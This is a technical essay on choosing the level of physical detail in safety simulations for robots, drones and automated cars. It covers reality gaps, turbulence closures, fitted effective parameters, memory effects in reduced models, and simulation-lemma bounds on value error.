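# Choosing how much physical detail a safety simulation must model

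## What a simulation leaves out, and why it must

A safety simulation is a simulated environment whose results people use to judge whether an agent will behave safely in the physical world. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a self-driving car's software, a robot arm or a drone. Engineers test agents in simulation because finding their faults in the physical world is slow and dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a company would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, that its automated cars match human drivers on fatalities. A change to the software can then require new evidence. In simulation, testers can stage a rare or hazardous situation as often as they need. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules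 for automated driving require manufacturers to make sure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

Every safety simulation leaves out some physics. Many omissions are harmless, but a few can reverse the conclusion about safety, so the builder has to decide which details to omit.

### The simulator as an approximate model

Robotics researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process, a system that moves from state to state under the agent's actions while the agent sees only part of it. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything about the robot and its environment that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A reward function $R$ scores each step, and the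 value of the policy is the total reward, usually discounted over time, that one can expect it to collect:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two further functions describe the world itself. The transition model $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, and the observation model $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each sensor reading. Nobody can write down the real versions. A simulator, in the account of Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, consists of computable stand-ins for them:

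$$T_{\text{sim}} \approx T_{\text{real}}, \qquad O_{\text{sim}} \approx O_{\text{real}}$$

The "state" in this notation is easy to define too narrowly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives delay as an example. If a real motor responds some milliseconds after a command, the commands that have not yet taken effect are part of the state, and a simulator that omits them treats the motor as responding instantly. A simulation also needs starting conditions and a test of success, and these can be wrong even when the physics is right. For example, a test may count a simulated robot as successful because it pushed a plug to the correct depth, even though the plug would fall out of a real socket.

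Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the world with respect to a stated quantity, and the word means little unless that quantity is given. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish it from realism, the broader resemblance between simulated and real scenes. For example, a simulated cabinet can look photorealistic but have low fidelity in how it opens because its hinge is in the wrong place.

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the world, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. A policy transfers when it behaves in the world as it did in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference in performance the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the models themselves. The distinction matters because the difference in performance depends on the policy as well as on the simulator. A policy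 that tolerates disturbances may do equally well in simulation and in the world even when the models disagree badly. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary for transfer.

The formula discards too much information for safety work. The absolute value hides whether the simulator underestimated or overestimated the danger, and a few disastrous runs may barely change the average over many runs.

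### Five kinds of omission

Aljalbout and colleagues compiled a long list of differences between simulated and physical robots. When choosing how much detail to model, we can group the physical differences into five kinds.

| Omission | In the simulator | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The battery always supplies full voltage. | Voltage drops under load, and the available torque drops with it. |
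| Fixed parameter that really varies | A gearbox has the same amount of play for ever. | Gears wear, and the play grows. |
| Coarse step in time or space | The program checks for collisions once per time step. | A brief contact can begin and end between two checks. |
| Idealised law | Bodies are perfectly rigid, and motors deliver torque at once. | Fingertips flatten under pressure, and torque lags behind the command. |
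| Simplified sensor | A depth camera reports every distance with the same small random error. | Shiny surfaces can return no reading at all. |

A simplified sensor introduces error into $O_{\text{sim}}$, while the other kinds of simplification introduce it into $T_{\text{sim}}$. These categories overlap. Motor lag, for example, looks like an idealised law when considering the torque equation, but like a missing variable when considering the current in the windings. The categories are still useful because the repairs differ. An engineer can correct a wrong friction coefficient by measurement and can expose a coarse time step by running the same case with a shorter one. A missing mechanism is harder to repair. *Physical AI* observes that if a model omits twisting cables or yielding gripper pads, no setting of its existing parameters will restore them.

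A team settles much of what its simulation leaves out when it chooses the software. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten widely used robot simulators. Six had no native model of fluids, and four had none of deformable objects such as cloth and rope. Only Gazebo could model sand or soil grain by grain, and only through an add-on built for force feedback in tasks like excavation. MuJoCo, PyBullet and SAPIEN lacked a GPS sensor. Developers extend these programs often, so the counts will have changed. Even so, a team that tests a digging robot in a simulator without a soil model has chosen to leave soil out, perhaps without realizing it.

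### Two uses and two errors

In training, the agent acts in the simulator, often for millions of steps, while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its value. Speed matters most at this stage, and a crude model is acceptable if a later stage catches whatever it taught the agent wrongly. In testing, the policy stays fixed while the tester evaluates it. Testing usually takes far fewer steps, so the simulator can include more detail. That detail is also more important in testing, because people will rely on the results when deciding whether to release the agent.

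*Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), a paper on drones that avoid collisions, describes what happens when a policy is trained in one simulator and validated in another. Earlier projects had given up accurate dynamics to make learning easier. Before any flight, they then had to validate the policy in a high-fidelity simulator, where it could hardly ever match its training performance. This added a gap between the two simulators to the existing gap between simulation and the real world. The drone team instead matched the simulated control response to the real one and trained in the detailed simulator from the start.

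That removes the extra gap but creates a different danger. If the same simulator is used for training and testing, the test omits everything the training omitted. A policy that depends on a perfect battery can then pass, because the battery in the test is also perfect. Training may even encourage such dependence, since an optimiser reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors.

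A simulation test can pass an unsafe agent or fail a safe one. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these results false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator makes the task easier than it is in reality, so real failures never show up. Leaving out the battery's voltage drop can cause this, because the simulated robot always has the torque to catch its balance. False alarms are failures that do not recur in reality. A perfectly rigid simulated fingertip may drop an object that a rubber one would hold, and engineers then spend their time on a simulator artefact, a behaviour that occurs only in the simulator. Since omissions can cause either error, engineers cannot assume that a simpler simulator errs on the side of caution.

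A false pass is worse than a false alarm, which wastes effort and may spoil a good design, because a false pass can let the failure happen on a public road. Reducing one error can also increase the other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs driving tests in three simulators, treating a failure as valid if all three reproduce it and as invalid if it occurs only in particular simulators. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a failure that appears in one simulator may be real if only that simulator models the physics behind it. The three simulators can also agree because they all omit the same thing. When the claim is about safety, a failure that the simulators disagree on deserves investigation before anyone discards it.

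### Why more detail does not settle the choice

The first problem with making a simulator as detailed as possible is the amount of computation required. This can grow quickly as detail is added, as it does for turbulent flow, the kind that buffets a drone.

In turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones, down to a size at which viscosity turns their motion into heat. A simulation that leaves nothing out needs a region big enough for the largest eddies and a grid fine enough for the smallest. The distance between those sizes depends on the Reynolds number, $Re = UL/\nu$, where $U$ is the speed of the flow, $L$ the size of the largest eddies and $\nu$ the viscosity. The smallest eddies have a size of about $\eta = (\nu^3/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$, the rate at which the flow dissipates energy, is roughly $U^3/L$. Substituting one into the other gives the number of grid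 points along each dimension:

$$\frac{L}{\eta} \approx Re^{3/4}$$

In three dimensions, the number of grid points needed to resolve every scale of a turbulent flow grows as $Re^{9/4}$, where $Re$ is the Reynolds number. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, so the total computation grows almost as the cube of the Reynolds number, according to the derivation in *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020). The same paper puts the range of scales in atmospheric flows at more than nine orders of magnitude.

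Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, worked out how much computation it takes to simulate flow along a flat plate, with a grid that coarsens away from the surface. When every eddy is resolved, the computation grows as $Re^{2.91}$, so a tenfold rise in the Reynolds number multiplies it by about 810. Resolving only the larger, energy-carrying eddies takes much less computation at any given Reynolds number, but the exponent is still 2.72, and the same tenfold rise multiplies the computation by about 520. The exponent falls to 1.14, and the multiplier to about 14, only when a simple model replaces the flow next to the surface. Nearly all the growth in computation therefore comes from a thin layer of fluid, but these formulas can't show whether the agent's behaviour depends on that layer. Yang and Griffin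 did not expect full resolution at practically relevant Reynolds numbers in the near future.

Detailed vehicle simulators can be slow enough to make training difficult. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to train a driving policy directly in one such simulator, BeamNG, which ran at about 2 steps per second. The policy did not converge within a comparable training budget. A simplified model distilled from BeamNG ran at about 6,000 steps per second and completed 150 million steps in about seven hours, which would have taken more than two years in BeamNG. The two attempts used different learning algorithms, so the difference in speed may not fully explain why the first policy failed to converge.

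*Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) reports even larger ratios between its reduced models and the simulator Chrono, up to about 8,300 for a robot arm and 58,400 for a tracked vehicle. These figures somewhat overstate the reduced models' advantage because many copies of them ran at once on a graphics processor, while Chrono ran as a single process. In the tracked-vehicle case, Chrono also had to simulate an arm.

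Even if computing were free, each mechanism added to a simulation would bring new coefficients, and these often can't be determined from recordings of a robot in motion. *Physical AI* points out that different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical trajectories, and that a grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction. A contact algorithm can guarantee that simulated soft bodies never pass through one another, but its user still has to find out how stiff a particular sponge is. Some coefficients are stored in firmware that the manufacturer restricts access to, and others change as the machine warms up or ages. In chaotic phenomena such as atmospheric turbulence, tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until even a perfect model would fail to reproduce a particular gust. A detailed model with many guessed values can therefore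 be less accurate than a crude one with a few settings fitted to measurements.

Detail can also make learning harder, and not only by slowing the simulation. A policy that trains in one detailed copy of one place may come to depend on that copy. *Physical AI* describes an experiment with "digital cousins", generated scenes that keep the layout and usable handles of a real scene without copying it exactly. Policies trained across a set of cousins succeeded in the real scene 90% of the time, against 25% for policies trained in a single faithful twin. The cousins were more varied as well as less faithful, so variety alone may explain the difference.

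Höfer, Bekris and colleagues (2021) warn in *Sim2Real in Robotics and Automation* that an overly simple world can make the simulated problem harder than the real one. They also think that imprecise simulators may be good enough for many purposes. For example, they point out that robots have to learn to work alongside people, but this doesn't require simulating a human brain.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies that develop or test automated driving, and found that they judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used to test. A simulator that is adequate for testing how a car plans its path may be unfit for testing its perception or the timing of its hardware. Nine interviews, most of them with existing contacts, cannot show how widely the industry shares this view. The research literature also gives little help in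 applying it. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor agreement and vehicle dynamics, and even those measurements do not establish which discrepancies between simulation and reality change a test's result.

Modeling the battery as a constant voltage is good enough for a controller that keeps plenty of torque in reserve, or for a robot that walks slowly across a level floor. But if the robot has to jump a ditch at the limit of its motors, the voltage drop may determine whether it gets across. The required detail also depends on the claim being tested. An error that hardly matters to the claim that the robot usually finishes its route can invalidate the claim that it never falls on a bystander. The builder therefore has to specify the agent, the task and the claim before choosing which physics to model.

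## When fine detail can be replaced by a few fitted numbers

A drone simulator can represent the air by its density and viscosity instead of tracking more molecular collisions than any computer could follow. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables or lower resolution. It is the main reason a simulation can leave out most physical detail and still predict how an agent will behave. The theory, which also explains when the replacement fails, comes from multiscale modelling, the study of systems in which small, fast processes shape large, slow ones.

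### Averaging over small, fast motions

Averaging is safest when a wide gap separates the scales. E and Engquist (2018), in *The Heterogeneous Multi-Scale Method*, express the condition with two times. The relaxation time $t_R$ is how long the small-scale process takes to settle after conditions change, and $t_M$ is the time over which the large-scale quantities change. The modeller needs room for an interval $\Delta t$ between them:

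$$t_R \ll \Delta t \ll t_M$$

Over an interval $\Delta t$, the air molecules collide so often that their starting arrangement stops mattering, while the wind hardly changes. The wind's present state is then enough to predict what it does next. E and Engquist point out that models of simple liquids lump all the molecular detail into the viscosity, and they find it "quite amazing" how well this works.

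The right number is often not the average of the fine-scale values. Suppose that heat from a robot's motor has to pass through a casing made of thin alternating layers, equally thick, with conductivities of 1 and 100. For flow in one dimension, the effective conductivity is the harmonic mean:

$$A = \left(\int_0^1 \frac{dy}{a(y)}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/100} \approx 1.98$$

The ordinary average of the two materials' thermal conductivities is 50.5. A simulator that used this value would let heat escape about 25 times too easily, so a motor that overheats in reality would stay cool in the simulation, even if the engineer had measured both materials correctly.

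### The closure problem and large-eddy simulation

Averaging the equations of motion is harder than averaging a material because the equations usually contain products. If the wind around a drone blows at 5 m/s half the time and 15 m/s the other half, its mean speed is 10 m/s, and the square of that mean is 100. But drag depends on the square of the speed at each moment, and the mean of those squares is 125. The difference of 25 comes entirely from the gusts, so a simulator that keeps only the mean wind can't calculate it. The coarse equations still contain a term that depends on the discarded detail, which is known as the closure problem. A closure is a rule that estimates this term from what the simulator has kept.

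Large-eddy simulation, the standard example, computes the big swirls in a turbulent flow and models the effect of the small ones. Meneveau (2010), in *Turbulence*, sets out the method. The modeller blurs the velocity field $u$ over a width $\Delta$, usually about one grid cell, and writes the blurred field as $\bar{u}$. Blurring the equations of fluid motion leaves one unknown, the subgrid stress:

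$$\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar{u}_i \bar{u}_j$$

This is the drone's missing 25 again, now for every pair of velocity components. Its main physical effect is to drain energy. On a grid too coarse to hold the small eddies, the energy that the large ones pass down would have nowhere to go. In 1963 the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed draining it with an extra "eddy" viscosity:

$$\nu_{\text{sgs}} = (c_s \Delta)^2 |\bar{S}|$$

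Here $|\bar{S}|$ measures how fast the resolved flow is stretching and shearing, and $c_s$ is a number the modeler chooses. For turbulence that looks the same in all directions, theory gives $c_s \approx 0.16$, and simulations with that value lose energy at very realistic rates.

The eddy viscosity is an effective parameter, a simulator setting that stands in for omitted detail so that the simulation reproduces observed behaviour. Its value depends on the grid, so no instrument could measure it in a sample of air. At the same rate of shearing, doubling the grid spacing $\Delta$ makes it four times larger.

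Large-eddy simulation succeeds even though turbulence has no clear gap between its scales. Meneveau's account suggests it works because the missing stress mainly has to remove the right amount of energy on average, and a crude formula can often do that without placing the small eddies correctly. A gap is therefore sufficient for averaging, but averaging can also work without one if the quantity of interest depends on the small scales only through something simple, such as the average rate of energy removal.

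The formula assumes that the small eddies are in balance with the large ones, but Meneveau says this is untrue when turbulence strikes the leading edge of a wing or when water flows through a pipe of changing width. Ansys' *Subgrid-Scale Models*, part of a flow simulator's manual, gives useful values of $c_s$ from 0.065 to 0.25, depending on the flow. The formula squares $c_s$, so the eddy viscosity varies almost fifteenfold over that range. Keeping the eddy viscosity positive also suppresses backscatter, the return of energy from small eddies to large ones. *Physics-Constrained Neural Closure for Lattice Boltzmann Large-Eddy Simulation* (2026) reports that classical closures still do not work well across different flows, Reynolds numbers and grids.

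### A joint with the wrong inertia

*Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this approach to robot simulators. Engineers usually measure a robot's inertia, damping and friction and copy the values into the simulator. Sun and colleagues argue that the simulated robot may move more like the real one if some of those values are deliberately wrong.

Their clearest case is a single joint with angle $q$. A controller pushes the joint towards a target angle $q_d$ with a torque that has two parts. One is proportional to the error in angle, $e = q_d - q$, with gain $K_P$, and acts like a spring. The other is proportional to the error in speed, with gain $K_D$, and acts like a damper. With inertia $J$, and dots for rates of change, the ideal joint obeys

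$$J\ddot{q} = K_P\,e + K_D\,\dot{e}$$

A simulator advances in steps, so its controller works with slightly old readings. Sun and colleagues represent this as a small delay $\delta t$, which shrinks as the simulation frequency rises:

$$J\ddot{q} = K_P\,[q_d - q(t-\delta t)] + K_D\,[\dot{q}_d - \dot{q}(t-\delta t)]$$

If the delay is short, the old angle is roughly the present angle minus the distance moved since, and the same goes for the speed:

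$$q(t-\delta t) \approx q - \delta t\,\dot{q}, \qquad \dot{q}(t-\delta t) \approx \dot{q} - \delta t\,\ddot{q}$$

Substituting these adds $\delta t K_P \dot{q} + \delta t K_D \ddot{q}$ to the right-hand side. The acceleration term belongs with the inertia on the left. In the other term, we can write $\dot{q}$ as $\dot{q}_d - \dot{e}$, which splits it into a part that joins the damping and a part that depends only on the target:

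$$(J - \delta t K_D)\,\ddot{q} = K_P\,e + (K_D - \delta t K_P)\,\dot{e} + \delta t K_P \dot{q}_d$$

The simulated joint therefore behaves as if it had less damping and less inertia than the engineer entered. To first order, entering $K_D + \delta t K_P$ for the damping and $J + \delta t K_D$ for the inertia corrects this, with $K_P$ unchanged. The last term makes the joint run ahead of a moving target by the distance the target covers in $\delta t$. A small change to the commanded speed removes this lead.

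Take $K_P = 100$ N·m/rad, $K_D = 2$ N·m·s/rad and $J = 0.05$ kg·m².

| Delay | Damping gain, uncorrected | Inertia, uncorrected | Damping gain to enter | Inertia to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.9 | 0.048 | 2.1 | 0.052 |
| 5 ms | 1.5 | 0.040 | 2.5 | 0.060 |

At 1 ms the errors are 5% or less, and many teams would ignore them. At 5 ms the uncorrected joint loses a quarter of its damping and a fifth of its inertia, which is enough to change whether a robot wobbles after a push.

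The derivation treats the real joint as free of delay. Real controllers also lag, so to first order only the difference between the simulator's delay and the robot's needs correcting. Applying the full correction to a simulator whose delay already matched the robot's would introduce an error.

The approximation also requires that the motion change little during one delay. Sun and colleagues' second-order terms show how the error grows with the delay. The next correction to the inertia, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta t^2 K_P$, is a fortieth of the first-order correction at 1 ms, an eighth at 5 ms and a quarter at 10 ms. Including it raises the inertia to enter at 5 ms from 0.060 to 0.06125, so the simple formula is still accurate to about 2% at that delay. The second-order terms also include one in the rate of change of acceleration, which no choice of $K_P$, $K_D$ or $J$ can reproduce.

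With the original gains, the exact delayed equation predicts oscillations that grow without limit once the delay exceeds about 15 ms. The first-order formulas still give positive damping and inertia at that delay, and they predict a stable joint until 20 ms. For these gains and smooth motion, the approximation is excellent at 1 ms, usable at 5 ms and misleading well before 15 ms. If a foot hits the ground and rebounds within 2 ms, its motion changes too quickly for the approximation to work with a 5 ms delay, whatever the gains.

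### Getting one moment right

Sun and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment in which only one moment of the simulated motion has to be right. In *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, Suresh and Atkeson (2026) taught a robot arm to tie a "flying knot". The arm swings a hanging rope upwards so that it forms a loop and strikes itself, and the free end flips through the loop.

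The rope model was a chain of 11 point masses, with the same parameter values for all seven ropes tested, which included a steel chain and stretchy latex tubing. A person demonstrated the knot once. The robot then attempted it while cameras tracked the rope. The learning method compared the rope's shape and velocity when it first touched itself with those in the demonstration, then used the model to convert the difference into a corrected command for the next attempt. The robot tied the knot within 10 attempts on every rope.

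The robot's success depended on reducing the error at the first contact. When Suresh and Atkeson weighted errors equally over the whole swing up to that contact, the robot failed, because it reduced early errors but allowed a larger error at the contact, which decided the outcome. Aiming at the first contact also meant that the model could omit the physics of rope striking rope. The exact parameter values mattered much less. Dividing the model's stiffness by 100 did not change the number of attempts the robot needed, although dividing it by 1,000 stopped the robot from learning the knot within 10 attempts.

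The experiment does not fully support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a coarse simulator can succeed if it preserves the state that determines the outcome. Suresh and Atkeson did not fit the chain to any rope, and its predictions differed greatly from the real motion. The chain only had to indicate roughly which way to change the command, which repeated trials on the real robot then refined. A safety simulation usually has to predict the outcome before anyone risks a real trial, and this chain could not have done so. The contact state was also an imperfect predictor, because the rope sometimes tied itself and then came undone as the swing continued.

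The general procedure that Sun and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Choose the observable behaviour to preserve, such as a joint's response or the state at a critical event.
2. Identify the physical details that the simulator will omit at the chosen resolution.
3. Select the smallest set of parameters that might absorb the effects of those details. Start from the measured values, but let them move.
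4. Determine the parameters from real measurements, then check them under new conditions. If the behaviour no longer matches, enlarge the set of parameters or the simulator.

The paper is a proposal. Apart from the derivation, its evidence comes from other people's experiments with the rope and a robotic fish, and it includes no comparison between a simulator tuned this way and one that uses measured values. The fourth step matters most for safety, since almost any model with enough adjustable numbers can match the data used to adjust it.

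### When the discarded detail has a memory

A small calculation by Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, shows what can go wrong when the gap between scales closes. Suppose that a system has two variables, and that the simulator keeps $x$ and discards $y$. Each changes at a rate that depends on both: $\dot{x} = A_{11}x + A_{12}y$ and $\dot{y} = A_{21}x + A_{22}y$. Solving the second equation for $y$ and substituting the answer into the first gives

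$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A_{11}x(t) + A_{12}A_{21}\int_0^t e^{A_{22}s}\,x(t-s)\,ds + A_{12}\,e^{A_{22}t}\,y(0)$$

With $y$ eliminated, the equation for $x$ includes an integral over earlier values of $x$, so the present value no longer determines what happens next. The last term depends on the initial value of $y$ and looks like noise to anyone who sees only $x$. The physicists Mori and Zwanzig found that, in general, an exact equation for the variables one keeps has a part that depends on their present values, a part that depends on their history, and a noise term.

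The equation also shows that one fitted number can replace $y$ only when $y$ settles quickly. In that case, $A_{22}$ is large and negative, and the exponential decays before $x$ has time to change. The integral then reduces to $x(t)/|A_{22}|$, so the only effect of $y$ is to change $A_{11}$ into $A_{11} + A_{12}A_{21}/|A_{22}|$.

The temperature of a motor's windings is one such slow variable. It changes over minutes, and the motor can sustain less torque as it rises. Suppose two robots stand in the same posture at the bottom of a staircase, one with cool motors and the other just back from climbing ten flights. A simulator with a fixed torque limit treats them as identical, so any limit the engineer chooses will be wrong for one of them. Adding temperature to the simulator's state fixes this.

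Klippenstein, Tripathy and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Memory in Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulations*, describe a practical check for whether time scales are well separated. The modeller compares how long the force on a particle stays correlated with itself and how long its velocity does. Friction without memory is justified only if the force loses its correlation much sooner. They report a case in which researchers replaced each molecule of decane, a chain of ten carbon atoms, with a single bead. The model reproduced diffusion and viscosity at 393 K but did worse at a lower temperature, where the time scales were not well separated. Two linked beads per molecule worked quite well there.

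Guesses about which memory effects are negligible can be wrong. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases in which accurate simulation required the memory term even though it was very small. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* states that averaging equations at a single time gives results that "will in general be wrong".

A reduced model can also misplace a threshold if it leaves out feedback from the detail it discards. In *Recovering hysteresis in reduced models of plasma turbulence*, Shaa, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied a plasma that switches from turbulent to orderly when a control parameter rises past one threshold, and switches back only when the parameter falls to a second, much lower threshold. A reduced model with 12 wave patterns still switched, but reproduced only about 16% of the distance between the two thresholds.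 When they added a variable for the energy in the discarded waves and let it act on the 12 patterns, the model recovered nearly all of the missing distance. Many wings similarly stall at one angle and recover only at a lower one, so a simulator that put the two angles too close together would let a stalled drone recover too early.

### Instability and rare events

Small errors grow in a chaotic system, so a closure can be accurate at each step and still ruin a long simulation. Meneveau describes closures that closely resemble the true subgrid stress in direct comparisons but produce unphysical flows when used in a simulation, because they remove too little energy.

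Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, tested whether neural networks could stand in for fine detail in a simplified model of large-scale currents in the atmosphere and ocean. The networks supplied the term missing from a coarse grid, after training on 100 simulated years of detailed data. Those trained only to predict the next two-hour step became unstable before the end of a 100-year run. Training on predictions of several days or more prevented this, but networks that gave a single answer then made the flow too smooth, with too little energy at scales below about 25 km. This happened because, beyond the range where the flow can be forecast, the single answer with the smallest average error is the long-run mean. Brolly also trained networks that drew random values, scoring them on the whole spread of outcomes. These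 kept the natural variability, and their error in the distribution of energy across scales was about a fifteenth of that of the best single-answer network.

The same flaw in a simulator's wind model would tend to produce a false pass. The average wind could be right but the gusts too weak, so a drone that crashes in strong gusts would look safe.

Rare events cause errors even without chaos, because averaging hides them. Consider a chain of 100 links in which each link has a 1% chance of a flaw that halves its strength. The average link has 99.5% of full strength, so a simulator that gave every link that value would predict that the chain holds almost its full load. Yet about 63% of such chains contain at least one flawed link and break at half the load. Cracks and other defects pose a similar problem, and E and Engquist treat them as a separate class because the coarse model is accurate enough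 everywhere except near the defect, where the modeller needs the detailed one. A builder may therefore be able to confine the extra detail to a small region, if someone knows where the weak point is. Averaging also assumes that nothing pushes the discarded motions in a particular direction, but an agent's own actions may do so.

### Using a fitted value under new conditions

An effective parameter combines a physical property with the average effect, during fitting, of whatever the simulator left out. If the omitted part changes, the parameter's correct value changes too, even though the physical property stays the same.

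Klippenstein and colleagues write that molecules in coarse-grained models of plastics move too fast because removing atoms removes friction. Researchers correct for this by rescaling time with a fitted factor. This method gave several successful predictions for single-component materials. For small molecules diffusing through a plastic, however, the two components needed different factors, and those factors depended on the mixture's proportions.

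A fitted model can fail when it is used to predict a different quantity, just as it can when conditions change. Shaa and colleagues' corrected plasma model got the thresholds right. When they used it to predict how fast particles leak across the magnetic field, it agreed with the detailed simulation at low values of the control parameter but underestimated the leakage at high ones.

Ordinary engineering changes can easily make a fitted value wrong, as the simulated joint shows. Suppose a team fits the damping gain at a delay of 5 ms and enters 2.5, so that the joint behaves with its true value of 2. If someone later doubles $K_P$ to 200 to make the robot stiffer, the simulated joint behaves as if its damping gain were 1.5, because the correction should have doubled too. If instead someone buys a faster computer and cuts the delay to 1 ms but keeps the fitted value, the effective gain rises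 to 2.4. That is 20% too much damping, and the simulation may not show an oscillation that the real robot will have. The safety test is then less reliable even though the simulator is more detailed, and the team would have to fit the damping gain and the inertia again to benefit from the shorter step.

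## Judging detail by its effect on decisions

Simulating a joint with 20% too much damping may hide a dangerous oscillation or make no difference, depending on the robot's task. Builders can use the theory of sequential decisions to tell these cases apart. Under this theory, a simulator's errors matter only to the extent that they change the value of a policy or which policy looks best.

### From errors in a step to errors in value

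The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study how agents explore, bounds the error in a policy's simulated value. Suppose the agent sees the whole state and the simulator has the right rewards but the wrong transitions. Let $e$ be the largest total-variation distance between $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ across all states and actions, where total-variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. If $e = 0.001$, the probability of any event in the next step differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between the simulator and reality.

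Let $V(s)$ be the value of a policy that starts from state $s$. It equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

$$V_{\text{real}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{real}}(s')\Big]$$

The simulated value obeys the same equation with $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{sim}}$. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive the lemma by subtracting one equation from the other. The rewards cancel, and the rest separates into two parts:

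$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\sum_{s'} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)\big(V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big) + \varepsilon(s,a)\Big]$$

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) - T_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V_{\text{sim}}(s')$$

The sum in the upper equation is the same gap in value one step later, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that this step adds. If every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $V_{\text{sim}}$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The average of such a function changes by at most $e$ times its range when one distribution replaces the other, so $|\varepsilon| \le eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Applying the equation again to the next state, and to the one after that, adds a discounted error for every later step. Together they come to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of a single step:

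$$|V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $e = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the largest possible value is 100 and the simulated value can be wrong by up to 9.9. A small error per step can have such a large effect because the denominator is squared. At this discount factor roughly 100 steps count, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a wrong state, and a single wrong state can lose all the reward that would have followed.

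The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, whereas training selects a policy in the simulator that must then be compared with the best policy for the real world. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the trained policy can fall short of the best one by at most twice the bound, because the trained policy's simulated value may be too high and the best policy's too low. Training also tends to select policies whose simulated values are too high.

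### Why the bound rarely helps to choose a simulator

Part of the looseness comes from the algebra. The standard proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh share $e$ of the probability at every step, and over a long run these shares can add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e)^t$, which leads, for rewards between 0 and 1, to

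$$|V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For the same numbers, the new bound is 9.0 instead of 9.9. The improvement is much larger over longer horizons. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second needs a discount factor of about 0.999 to look ten seconds ahead. With that discount factor, the original bound allows an error of 999 on a scale of 1,000, while the new one allows about 500.

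Nobody can tighten that bound without more information about the problem, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it exactly. In their example, the real agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. The simulated agent has a chance $e$ at each step of entering a state with no reward and no way out. Most simulator errors are much milder than this. A slightly wrong friction coefficient usually moves the robot to a neighbouring state with nearly the same future reward, but the bound is the same as if the error ended all future reward.

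The bound also uses the worst error anywhere, even in states the agent never reaches. The derivation by Dann and colleagues allows a finer version that weights the error at each state and action by how often the policy reaches them. This version helps someone testing a finished policy, but it requires knowing where the policy will go in the real world.

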